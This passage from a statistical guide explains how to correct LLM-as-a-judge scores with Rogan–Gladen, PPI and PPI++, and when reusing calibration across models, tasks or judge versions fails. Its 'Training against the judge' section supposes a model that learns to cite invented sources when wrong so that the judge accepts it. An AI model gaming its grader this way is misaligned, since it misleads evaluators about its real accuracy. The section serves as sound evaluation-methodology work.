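u(θ)² = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²·q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²·q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / J²

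where n is the number of test answers, m0 the number of incorrect calibration answers and m1 the number of correct ones.

With 1,000 test answers, 100 calibration answers of each kind and a true accuracy of 0.50, the three terms in the bracket are 0.00024 for the raw score, 0.00053 for the specificity and 0.00023 for the sensitivity. They add up to 0.00099. Dividing by J² = 0.36 gives 0.00275, and the square root is 0.052. The uncorrected score has an error of 0.10, so the correction roughly halves the error.

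As with the generous judge, most of the uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Unlimited test answers would reduce the uncertainty only from 0.052 to 0.046.

### When correcting makes the error larger

At a true accuracy of 0.70, the same judge gives a raw score of 0.72. The bias is 0.02 and the scatter is 0.014, so the typical error is √(0.02² + 0.014²) = 0.025. The corrected score is right on average, but its uncertainty is 0.048, so correcting nearly doubles the typical error.

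The correction therefore fails Eurachem's criterion. For the example judge, correcting increases the error whenever the true accuracy is between about 0.63 and 0.87, which corresponds to raw scores between 0.68 and 0.82. Greiner showed in 2003 that Rogan–Gladen can increase the error in disease surveys too, as Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*.

More labels help slowly here. With a true accuracy of 0.70 and 1,000 test answers, the correction would be worthwhile only if there were more than 4,200 calibration answers of each kind, because dividing by J also magnifies the scatter of the raw score. With unlimited test answers, about 440 of each kind would be enough.

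When comparing models, an evaluator should treat all scores the same way, because correcting only the scores that seem to need it puts the models on different scales. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 0.62 and 0.66. If the evaluator corrects the first score to 0.62 but leaves the second at its raw value of 0.70, the gap appears to be 8 points instead of 4.

A raw score also does not show whether it needs correcting. The usual 95% interval around the raw score contains the true accuracy when that is 0.70 but misses it when it is 0.50.

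### Weak judges and the cost of dividing by J

Because of the division by J², halving J at least quadruples the squared uncertainty. The judges in the table are equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. The tested model has a true accuracy of 0.50, and there are 1,000 test answers, plus 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers.

| Accuracy on each kind | J | Uncertainty of the corrected score |
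|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.033 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 0.069 |
| 60% | 0.2 | 0.19 |
| 55% | 0.1 | 0.39 |

An evaluator with 200 human labels could instead average the human grades and not use a judge. If the 200 answers are chosen at random from the test set, this average has an uncertainty of √(0.25/200) = 0.035. Only the best judge in the table gives a lower uncertainty, and the judge in the worked example gives 0.052.

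Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, worked out when the corrected score beats human labels alone. With unlimited test answers and a judge equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, J must be at least 0.71, so the judge must be right about 85% of the time. Even with a judge that is right 90% of the time, the corrected score beats human labels only when the true accuracy is between 0.17 and 0.83. The paper also measured seven recent judges on human votes from Chatbot Arena. None met the condition, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier task, GPT-4.1 mini met it.

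*Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, from the job-search company Indeed, describes a case where a language model classified about 4,000 records and people checked about 100 of them. The model's sensitivity was 73.5% and its specificity 77.8%, so J was 0.51. The correction raised the estimate from 56.4% to 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. If the 100 records were a random sample, the average of the human labels alone would have had an interval of about ±9 points, half as wide as the corrected one.

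### Estimates below zero

The example judge marks 30% of incorrect answers as correct, so its raw score should never fall much below 0.30. Suppose the true accuracy is 0.02 and the raw score is 0.312. If the calibration set gives a specificity of 0.66 instead of 0.70, the corrected score is (0.312 + 0.66 − 1)/0.56 = −0.05. With 100 calibration answers of each kind, the standard error of the corrected score is 0.079, and about 40% of corrected scores would be negative.

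Negative estimates are normal when most of the raw score comes from false positives, because the correction subtracts a large, uncertain number. Replacing negative estimates with zero makes each result look sensible but biases the average upward, in this example to about 0.04, twice the true value.

In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026), four language models recommended items from three catalogues, and a judge decided whether each item existed. For films, the judge classified only 0.6% to 2.7% of recommendations as non-existent. The human-labelled sample contained three non-existent films, so the estimate of how often the judge recognises one was based on only those three labels. Three of the four corrected rates for films were negative. For toys, where about half of the recommended items did not exist, the correction widened the range from 49.3–61.0%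 to 44.4–65.4% and didn't change the order of the catalogues. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result.

The problem matters for safety evaluations, which often measure rare events. The formula also applies when the judge marks answers as harmful instead of correct. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of those and 2% of the harmless ones. It then flags 2.9% of all answers, and about two thirds of the flags are false. If humans label 100 harmless answers to measure the false-flag rate, the corrected rate is 1% with an uncertainty of 1.6 percentage points. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.2 points would take about 6,200 labelled harmless answers.

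### Intervals and the choice of calibration answers

The formula for u(θ) works poorly with small calibration sets. If the judge marks all 20 correct answers as correct, the estimated sensitivity is 1 and its estimated uncertainty is 0, which is too optimistic. Lee and colleagues use an adjustment from epidemiology that adds one success and one failure to the counts behind q0 and q1, adds about two of each to the test counts, and shifts the centre of the interval slightly. For the worked example, this gives a 95% interval from 0.39 to 0.60.

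They tested the interval in simulations with the same judge and numbers of answers as in the worked example, at 21 true accuracies from 0 to 1. Over 10,000 repetitions, the corrected interval contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at all 21. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few accuracies near the point where the errors cancel. On Chatbot Arena data, with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration, the corrected intervals contained the true win rates of six models 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 0.18 to 0.27 wide.

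Resampling can also produce an interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 classified pairs of comments by different reviewers as similar or dissimilar. On 164 human-labelled pairs, it got 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones right. The researchers redrew the 82 reviewed papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times, and applied the correction each time. Redrawing the papers also accounts for the resemblance between pairs from the same paper, which the formula ignores.

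Lee and colleagues also calculated how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels between correct and incorrect answers. For an accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1)·√((1 − q0)/(1 − q1))

An evaluator should label more of whichever kind of answer, correct or incorrect, is common in the test set and more often misjudged. With a raw score of 0.60 in the worked example, the rule gives 107 incorrect and 93 correct answers, which hardly changes the uncertainty. At a true accuracy of 0.02, it gives 159 incorrect and 41 correct answers and reduces the uncertainty from 0.079 to 0.064. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with 10 answers of each kind to get rough error rates. But nobody knows whether an answer is correct until a human has graded it, so finding 41 correct answers from such a weak model could mean grading about 2,000.

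### Prediction-powered inference

If the evaluator can have humans grade a random sample of the evaluated model's own answers, there is a simpler correction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, or PPI, take the average of the machine's predictions on the large unlabelled set and subtract its average error on the labelled set:

θ = p − (average of judge's verdict minus human label)

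In the worked example, suppose humans grade 200 of the model's answers and find 100 correct, while the judge marks 120 of the same 200 as correct. The judge's average error is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the corrected score is 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50. This is the same calculation as for the generous judge at the start, so PPI works for grades on a scale as well as yes-or-no verdicts.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can also handle scales, but the evaluator must estimate how often the judge mistakes each grade for each of the others. With six grades, this takes 30 error rates. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge that avoided extreme grades when rating 1,000 papers, of which 250 deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave this grade to 312 papers on average. The correction reduced the count to 265 but raised the standard error from 2.4 to 11.8.

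PPI doesn't divide by J, so a weak judge doesn't magnify the errors. But a poor judge can still make the estimate less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fixed this by giving the judge's contribution a weight λ:

θ = H + λ·(p − p_cal)

Here H is the average human label on the calibration set, p_cal is the judge's average on the same answers, and p is its average on the test answers. If the judge scores the two sets equally, the estimate is simply the human average. If it scores the test answers higher, the labelled sample was probably a little worse than the rest, and the estimate moves up by a fraction λ of the difference. With λ = 0 the judge has no influence, and λ = 1 gives PPI. The method chooses the λ with the smallest estimated uncertainty. For a judge with yes-or-no verdicts, the best value is

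λ = n/(n + m) · θ(1 − θ)·J / (p(1 − p))

where m is the number of labelled answers. In the worked example, λ is 0.52. As J approaches 0, so does λ, and the estimate falls back on the human labels.

Fiedler showed that the formula becomes identical to Rogan–Gladen when λ is 1/J. This is the only λ that gives the right answer when the labelled answers come from a different model than the one being scored, because the human average H then describes the wrong model. In the worked example 1/J is 1.67, about three times the best weight. If the evaluator draws an unlucky sample in which only 46% of the answers are correct, a weight of 1.67 recovers the missing 4 points on average, while a weight of 0.52 recovers little more than 1 point. But the larger weight also multiplies the random differences between the judge's two averages by 1.67, and this adds more error than the better recovery removes.

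### What each method requires

The table compares the methods on the worked example, with 1,000 test answers that only the judge grades and 200 randomly chosen answers that humans grade as well. The figures are typical errors calculated from large-sample formulas.

| Method | True accuracy 0.50 | True accuracy 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.101 | 0.025 |
| Human labels alone | 0.035 | 0.032 |
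| Rogan–Gladen | 0.052 | 0.048 |
| PPI | 0.034 | 0.032 |
| PPI++ | 0.029 | 0.027 |

The raw score wins at 0.70 only because the judge's errors nearly cancel there, and PPI++ is almost as good without relying on this.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, with a random calibration sample, PPI has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge that does better than chance. They also proved that PPI++ with the best λ reaches the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no verdicts. Their simulations each used 2,000 answers, of which humans labelled 1% to 10%. For a judge that was right 60% of the time, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

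They also tested the methods on human votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models, using GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each comparison had 414 to 494 votes, and a random 10% served as the calibration set. J was between 0.14 and 0.46.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals exclude almost none of the possible win rates, which run from 0 to 1. PPI++ is much better, but the 41 to 49 human votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval about 0.25 wide. These judges added nothing useful to the human votes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic describe PPI++ as essentially never worse than human labels alone, but that result holds for large samples, and with fewer than 50 labels, estimating λ adds error.

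Fiedler found the same with a larger calibration set. Mistral Large assessed the reasoning in Gemma 3 12B's answers to multiple-choice law questions, without seeing the final choices. The answer key provided the true labels, and about 370 questions were used for calibration. The true accuracy was 0.33, the raw score was 0.72 and J was 0.14. Rogan–Gladen gave 0.02, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.38, and PPI++ gave 0.37, with an interval from 0.32 to 0.42. The calibration set put the specificity at 0.28. A specificity of 0.32, which is well within the uncertainty, would have raised the Rogan–Gladen estimate to 0.24. The PPI++ interval is no narrower than 370 labels would give without the judge.

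These comparisons favour PPI++ because the calibration set is a random sample of the evaluated model's own answers. Both PPI and PPI++ need such a sample, so each new model needs new labels. Rogan–Gladen needs only enough correct and enough incorrect answers, in any proportion, provided the judge errs on each kind as often as it does in the test set. In principle, an evaluator could therefore reuse one calibration set for several models.

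### When the share of correct answers changes

Lee and colleagues recommend Rogan–Gladen despite its larger variance because it still works when accuracy differs between the calibration set and the test set. Suppose 80% of the calibration answers are correct, perhaps because the questions are easier, but only 50% of the test answers are. The judge has the same error rates on both sets, and it marks 78% of the calibration answers and 60% of the test answers as correct.

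| Method | Estimate (true accuracy 0.50) |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.80 |
| PPI++ with λ = 0.52 | 0.71 |
| PPI | 0.62 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.50 |

On the calibration set, the judge's two kinds of error almost cancel, so PPI estimates an average error of only −0.02 and adds 0.02 to a raw score that is 0.10 too high. Rogan–Gladen measures the two error rates separately, and neither depends on how many of the answers are correct. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations that varied the share of correct calibration answers from 0.25 to 0.75. Chen, Lu and colleagues left changes in this share to future work.

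Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested the claim on 9,999 pairs from Chatbot Arena, though they had proposed a competing method that uses the judge's numerical scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. They varied the share of calibration pairs that the first answer had won and kept the test set unchanged. The bias of Rogan–Gladen stayed below 0.007 on average, while their own method was off by up to 0.14 in either direction. But when the calibration and test sets matched, their method had a typical error of 0.004, against 0.061 for Rogan–Gladen with its best threshold. PPI++ or a method based on scores is therefore more precise when the calibration set is a random sample of the test answers, but Rogan–Gladen is safer when the calibration set has a different share of correct answers.

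This robustness holds only if the judge's verdict depends only on whether the answer is correct. A verbosity bias breaks this condition. Suppose the judge recognises 80% of short incorrect answers but only 60% of long ones. A calibration set with equal numbers of short and long incorrect answers gives a specificity of 0.7. If the evaluated model writes only long answers and is right half the time, the raw score is 0.65 and the corrected score is 0.58, so the correction removes less than half of the error.

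Lee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's score, and then combining the results. In the example, this would give 0.50. But every group needs its own calibration labels, and the evaluator now has to know which features affect the judge.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used 288 audited ratings to correct the difference between two experimental conditions. The 95% interval ran from −0.15 to +0.20, so it was unclear which condition scored higher. The paper notes that labelling more answers from the same source would narrow the interval, but the result would still rest on the assumption that the error rates in the audit also apply to the 300 cases being measured.

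## Checking whether a correction holds for other tasks and other evaluated models

Eurachem advises correcting a bias only if the correction is right for every sample within the method's scope. Chemists check this when they validate a method, by measuring the bias at different concentrations and in different materials. A judge's scope is the tasks, evaluated models and kinds of answer it will grade. An evaluator who has measured the judge's errors on some of these has to find out whether the measurements apply to the others.

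Whether a correction holds across tasks can depend on the bias, even for one judge. Xu, Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B as a judge on nine sets of questions. A cue that made an answer's source look less prestigious lowered its score by 0.3 to 0.5 points on all nine, so a single correction would fit them fairly well. But the note about unfavourable reviews, described earlier, lowered scores more than twice as much on common-sense questions as on medical ones.

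### Sharing one calibration set between two models

With the Rogan–Gladen correction, an evaluator can reuse one model's calibration set for another model only if the judge has the same error rates on both. Fiedler examined what happens when the rates differ, using ΔJ for the difference in J between the two models.

With shared calibration, the specificity cancels when the evaluator subtracts one corrected score from the other:

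corrected gap = (p_A − p_B) / J

where p_A and p_B are the raw scores of models A and B. The correction only magnifies the raw gap. It can't change which model is ahead, so if the judge's errors have put the wrong model in front, the correction increases the false lead.

Suppose the evaluator has calibrated the example judge on model B's answers, where its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity is 0.7. On model A's answers the specificity is only 0.6, perhaps because A's mistakes are harder to spot.

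| | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 0.50 | 0.55 | −0.05 |
| Raw score | 0.65 | 0.63 | +0.02 |
| Corrected with B's error rates | 0.583 | 0.55 | +0.033 |

Fiedler derives the error in A's corrected score:

error = [θ_A·Δq1 − (1 − θ_A)·Δq0] / J_B

Here θ_A is A's true accuracy, J_B is J on B's answers, and Δq1 and Δq0 are the judge's sensitivity and specificity on A's answers minus those on B's. In the example, the error is 0.5 × 0.1/0.6 = 0.083. If J_B were 0.2, the same difference in specificity would inflate A's score by 0.25.

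The usual interval doesn't account for this error. With 100 calibration answers of each kind, the uncertainty of J adds only 0.003 to the uncertainty of the corrected gap, because the uncertainty of J is multiplied by the small raw gap.

Fiedler simulated two models whose accuracies differed by 0.05, and a judge that was equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. J was 0.3 on one model's answers and higher by ΔJ on the other's. The error of the shared correction grew with ΔJ. At a ΔJ of 0.3, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. For example, models with true accuracies of 0.70 and 0.75 would have raw scores of 0.56 and 0.65. The raw gap of 0.09 is already larger than the true 0.05, and dividing it by either model's J widens it further, to 0.30 with a J of 0.3 or 0.15 with a J of 0.6. PPI++ intervals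 computed with labels for each model had close to their nominal 95% coverage throughout. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed much of the bias, but their intervals were wide.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on mathematics and biology questions from MMLU-Pro, the multiple-choice benchmark that also supplied the earlier law questions. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B judged the models' reasoning, and the answer key again provided the true labels. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration, 430 in mathematics and 239 in biology. The shared correction used labels only for Qwen's answers, as if Qwen were the established model and Gemma a new one without labels.

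| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen 2.5 | ΔJ (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.397 | 0.516 | −0.119 (−0.253 to 0.016) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.642 | 0.671 | −0.030 (−0.140 to 0.082) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.094 | 0.382 | −0.289 (−0.456 to −0.125) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.181 | 0.528 | −0.347 (−0.505 to −0.190) |

The next table shows estimates of Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's. PPI++ used as many labels in total as the shared correction, and the separate Rogan–Gladen corrections used twice as many.

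| Subject and judge | True gap | Raw | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Separate Rogan–Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |

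In biology, Gemma 3 was right on 76.6% of the test questions and Qwen 2.5 on 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers in the calibration set but only 74.6% of Gemma's, and it accepted more than 60% of the incorrect answers from either model. The raw scores were therefore 69.9% for Gemma and 82.6% for Qwen, which put Qwen 12.7 points ahead even though it was less accurate. Applying the correction calibrated on Qwen's answers to both models divided this gap by the judge's J of 0.382 and increased Qwen's lead to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Because the judge rejected almost none of Qwen's correct answers, this shared correction treated nearly every rejected Gemma answer as incorrect and estimated Gemma's accuracy at 24%.

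Even with separate labels for Gemma, the Rogan–Gladen correction gave an interval from 0 to 1 for its accuracy, because J was only 0.094. PPI++ identified the better model but estimated its lead at about three times the true size. Both judges' PPI++ estimates use the same labelled questions and, with J so low, rely heavily on the human labels. An unlucky choice of calibration questions probably explains why both estimates were too high.

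In mathematics the two models were practically tied, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval for that lead included zero. For Mistral Large, Fiedler calculates that the mismatch in error rates explains 5.4 of the 7.3 points by which the correction underestimated Gemma.

### Checking J for each model

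Fiedler recommends estimating J separately on each model's answers before deciding whether to share a calibration set. J has to be high enough for a stable correction, and ΔJ has to be small relative to its uncertainty. Fiedler sets no threshold for J. An interval for ΔJ that excludes zero rules out sharing, but one that includes zero doesn't show that sharing is safe, as the mathematics results demonstrate.

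ΔJ can also be zero when the judge's error rates differ between models. If the judge's acceptance rate is 10 percentage points higher for A than for B, on both correct and incorrect answers, J is the same for both models. But correcting A's score with B's error rates makes it too high by 0.1/J, or 17 points at a J of 0.6.

Something similar happened on Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large accepted 36% of Gemma's incorrect answers and 20% of Qwen's, and it accepted 71% of Gemma's correct answers and 65% of Qwen's. The interval for ΔJ included zero (−0.245 to 0.038), but the interval for the difference in specificity did not (−0.245 to −0.073). The shared correction put Gemma ahead by 20.8 points when the true lead was 1.2. Evaluators should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

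These comparisons need many labels. For the example judge, with m correct and m incorrect labelled answers from each model,

u(ΔJ)² = 2·[q1(1 − q1) + q0(1 − q0)] / m

With m = 100, u(ΔJ) is 0.077, so the 95% interval is about ±0.15. Narrowing it to ±0.05 would take 960 answers of each kind from each model.

Checking a correction on a new model also requires many of the labels that reuse was meant to save. Suppose an evaluator labels 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from the new model and finds the same error rates as for the old one. Sampling error still leaves an uncertainty of about 0.065 in the bias that reuse might introduce. Correcting the new model's score with those 200 labels gives a total uncertainty of 0.052, as calculated earlier. Once an evaluator has labels for a model, it is better to correct the score with them than to use them only to approve an older correction. Reuse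 saves labels mainly in later evaluations of models that have already passed the check.

### Differences between benchmarks

Norman and colleagues compared their 21 judges on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has human preferences, JudgeBench has pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, and RewardBench has pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so an evaluator can't assume that a correction for one judge will hold for another, even in the same family. Soumik found that length preferences also differ between judges.

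In a swap test of sixteen of the judges, the median judge also changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. From MT-Bench to JudgeBench, the rate rose from 7.7% to 25.3% for Llama 3.3 70B and from 12.7% to 38.0% for GPT-4o mini, but fell by about 40% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A higher rate doesn't prove a stronger bias, because judges flip more verdicts on close pairs anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 shows a clearer change with the task. It strongly favoured the second of two summaries in the test by Zhang and colleagues, but its position bias on MT-Bench was only 0.041.

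The judges' ranking by Cohen's kappa also changed. Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to fifth. Much of this movement means little, because all 21 judges fall within 13.5 points of kappa on MT-Bench, with an average of about 0.6 points between neighbours. On JudgeBench they spread over 60 points. Even so, Llama's kappa dropped from 0.465 to 0.283, so its agreement with people on MT-Bench is a poor guide to how well it recognises correct answers.

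Norman and colleagues also warn that percentage agreement overstates a judge's quality, since 85% agreement on MT-Bench corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Chance agreement, which they give as the reason, explains only part of the difference, because correcting 85% for a one-in-three chance of agreeing gives (0.85 − 0.33)/0.67 = 0.78. The rest probably arises because their percentage leaves out pairs that humans called ties, while kappa appears to count them. If so, a judge's kappa on MT-Bench depends partly on how the judge handles ties, which matters much less on tasks where one answer is plainly correct.

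They recommend validating a judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, using both answer orders and at least three repeated runs. Repeated runs can't replace testing both orders, because Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts every time (a test–retest reliability of 0.992) but had the largest position bias of all 21 judges.

### Differences between tasks

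Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, audited judges on three programming tasks. The judges had to pick the correct one of two solutions, two repairs of faulty code, or two software tests. The researchers added notes to the prompt that described the first answer favourably without changing the code, such as one that attributed it to a well-known model and the other answer to an anonymous system. They ran each comparison with the correct answer first and again with it second.

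The table is calculated from their accuracy figures. It shows how many percentage points more or less often the judge chose the answer described in the note, averaged over cases where that answer was correct and cases where it was incorrect.

| Note about the first answer | Judge | Writing code | Repairing code | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comes from a well-known model | Qwen3-4B | +1 | +2 | −8 |
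| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +5 | +6 | 0 |
| Follows an expert handbook | Qwen3-4B | +4 | +6 | −2 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +19 | +19 | +19 |
| Has a confident tone | Qwen3-4B | +9 | +8 | +9 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | +34 | +31 | +26 |
| Is long and detailed | Qwen3-4B | −7 | −3 | −12 |
| | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | −29 | −14 | −37 |

With Qwen2.5-Coder-3B as the judge, the handbook note had the same effect on all three tasks, so one correction would work for all of them. But the effect of the note about length more than doubled between repairing code and writing tests. With Qwen3-4B as the judge, naming the evaluated model raised its score slightly on two tasks and lowered it on the third, writing tests. A correction fitted on code repair would subtract two points from the named model's score on writing tests, when it should add eight. Qwen3-4B gave a verdict in the required format in only 44% of cases,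 so its figures are less certain and describe only the pairs it answered.

Zhao and colleagues report the same reversal for a GPT judge. When the note named a well-known model, the judge's accuracy rose from 82.9% to 86.3% on code repair and fell from 77.5% to 62.5% on tests. These figures can't independently confirm the reversal, because in all 12 rows of the GPT results the overall accuracy equals that of Qwen3-4B plus a constant for each task: 12.48 points for writing code, 8.50 for repairing it and 19.03 for tests. The accuracies of two different judges would almost certainly not differ by such constant amounts.

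### Correcting by group

If a bias varies, an evaluator can model the variation. Katoch and colleagues gave each judge its own term for order bias, and the same approach works for groups of answers. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) does this with multicalibration, which requires a judge's stated confidence to be accurate within many groups at once.

Suppose a judge says of many pairs that the first answer has a 70% chance of being the one people prefer, and people do prefer it 70% of the time. The judge seems well calibrated. But when the first answer is the longer one, people prefer it in 60% of these pairs, and when it is the shorter one, in 80%. A correction that treats all pairs alike would change nothing. Multicalibration lowers the confidence to 60% for the longer answers and raises it to 80% for the shorter ones. The method defines a group's bias as

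bias(group) = largest |average of (human choice − confidence)| over all bands of confidence

where the human choice is 1 if people preferred the first answer and 0 if they preferred the second. Looking at each band separately, for example all pairs with a confidence between 0.6 and 0.8, prevents errors at high and low confidence from cancelling.

CallM corrects a judge's confidence without a list of biases. It represents the text of each answer in a pair as a vector, subtracts one vector from the other, and compresses the difference. An algorithm then uses the compressed difference and the judge's confidence to find groups of pairs where that confidence doesn't match human choices, and adjusts the confidence for those groups.

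With Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge and five datasets of 709 to about 74,000 pairs, the median reduction in calibration error was 64% for position, 60% for verbosity and 46% for preference for the judge's own model family. The best competing results were 36%, 22% and 31%. Accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. Some of this gain may have little to do with bias, because the algorithm also uses the content of the answers and can learn from the labels which answers people prefer. Adding explicit inputs for which answer was longer, which came first and which came from the judge's family helped further, and cut the remaining verbosity error by another 32% on average.

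The guarantee weakens for rare groups. With a single band of confidence, the limit on the remaining bias is proportional to one over the square root of the group's share of pairs, so a group that is 100 times rarer has a limit ten times looser. The guarantee doesn't cover groups absent from the calibration data, and a new evaluated model or task is often such a group. The experiments don't test this case, because each correction was fitted on four fifths of a dataset and tested on the rest.

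Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested transfer between tasks with a simpler correction that rescales all of a judge's confidence scores in the same way. They fitted it on one of eight kinds of task, such as mathematics, summaries or code, and applied it to another, in 1,176 combinations with 13 judges. They first tested whether a change in the share of correct answers between two tasks predicts that a correction will fail. The correlation between this change and the error was only 0.25 for one answering model, with an interval that included zero, and 0.09 for another.

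The share of correct answers is a poor warning because it can stay the same while a judge's probabilities become wrong. For example, a judge might give half of the answers a 75% chance of being correct and the other half 25%, with both probabilities accurate on the first task. On the second task the labels are reversed, so only 25% of the answers it favours are correct, and 75% of the others. Half of the answers are correct on each task, but on the second every probability is off by 50 percentage points. Afrin and Shihab also prove that labels from the old task, combined with unlabelled answers from the new one, can't guarantee a valid correction, because some tasks look identical until humans label them.

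The harm rate, a measure of how often rescaling did damage, was 0.34 for a correction carried over from another task and 0.09 for one fitted on 16 labels from the new task. The two corrections aren't fully comparable, because the carried-over one had two adjustable numbers and the new one had only one. The evaluated models were also very small, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

### Training against the judge

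Training a model to score well with a judge changes the answers that the judge grades, so a calibration made before training no longer applies. The same happens, usually to a lesser degree, when a developer picks the best of many answers by the judge's score or adjusts a prompt until the score rises.

Suppose the example judge's 30% acceptance rate for incorrect answers is an average over two kinds of answer. The judge accepts 10% of plainly wrong answers and 70% of wrong answers that cite an invented source, and the second kind makes up a third of the incorrect answers in the calibration set. The evaluated model is right half the time, so its raw score is 0.60 and its corrected score is 0.50.

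Training then rewards whatever the judge accepts, and the model learns to cite an invented source whenever it is wrong. It is still right half the time, but the judge now accepts 70% of its incorrect answers, so the raw score rises to 0.80 and the corrected score to 0.83. The correction has increased the false gain from 20 points to 33. The evaluator can't detect this by calculating J and ΔJ from labels collected before the training. Fiedler lists this kind of mismatch between calibration answers and later answers as one the two checks would miss.

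### A procedure for reusing a correction

The table gives a starting point for a judge about as accurate as the one in the examples. Weaker judges need more labels.

| What changes | What to collect | When to stop reusing the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | Human labels for about 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from the new model | The 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity, specificity or J excludes zero |
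| Task | The same number of labels for each new task | The same result as for a new model |
| Task, when correcting only for answer order | 100 pairs judged in both orders, without human labels | The order term b differs from the earlier estimate by more than about 0.4 |
| Length, format or tone of the answers | 100 labels of each kind for each group, such as short and long answers | Sensitivity or specificity differs clearly between the groups |
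| Training or selection with the judge's scores | A new random sample of about 200 labelled answers from the resulting model | Always |

The limit of 0.4 for the order term is twice the uncertainty of the difference between two estimates that are each uncertain by 0.15.

For a model that is right half the time, a correction that passes the check with 100 labels of each kind may still be off by about 13 points in either direction. That is accurate enough to tell a very good model from a very poor one. To separate closer models, the evaluator should use the new labels to compute a PPI++ estimate of each model's own score, provided the labels come from a random sample of that model's answers. Reusing the correction with a possible error of 5 points would take about 670 labels of each kind for each model.

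## Rechecking a correction when the judge model changes

Every estimate in a correction, whether an order term, a length coefficient or a pair of error rates, describes one version of a judge. When the developer replaces that version, the estimate may no longer be accurate, even if the task and the evaluated models stay the same.

### Drift and replacement

*Instrumental drift*, a vocabulary entry from the Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), defines drift as a "continuous or incremental change over time in indication", or reading, that comes from the instrument itself. A kitchen scale drifts if its spring slowly weakens. If the scale was exact in January and read 4 g too high in March, it was probably about 2 g too high in February, and its owner can correct February's readings by that amount.

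A judge changes abruptly when the developer releases another model, edits a hidden instruction or alters the software that runs the model. A model with fixed weights doesn't drift gradually as a worn instrument can, so the evaluator shouldn't interpolate between the old correction and the new one. The evaluator has to know when the change happened in order to apply the old correction to earlier verdicts and the new one to later verdicts.

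Sunkavalli measured the effect of five replacements on the essay scores described earlier, which run from 0 to 1000.

| Replacement | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

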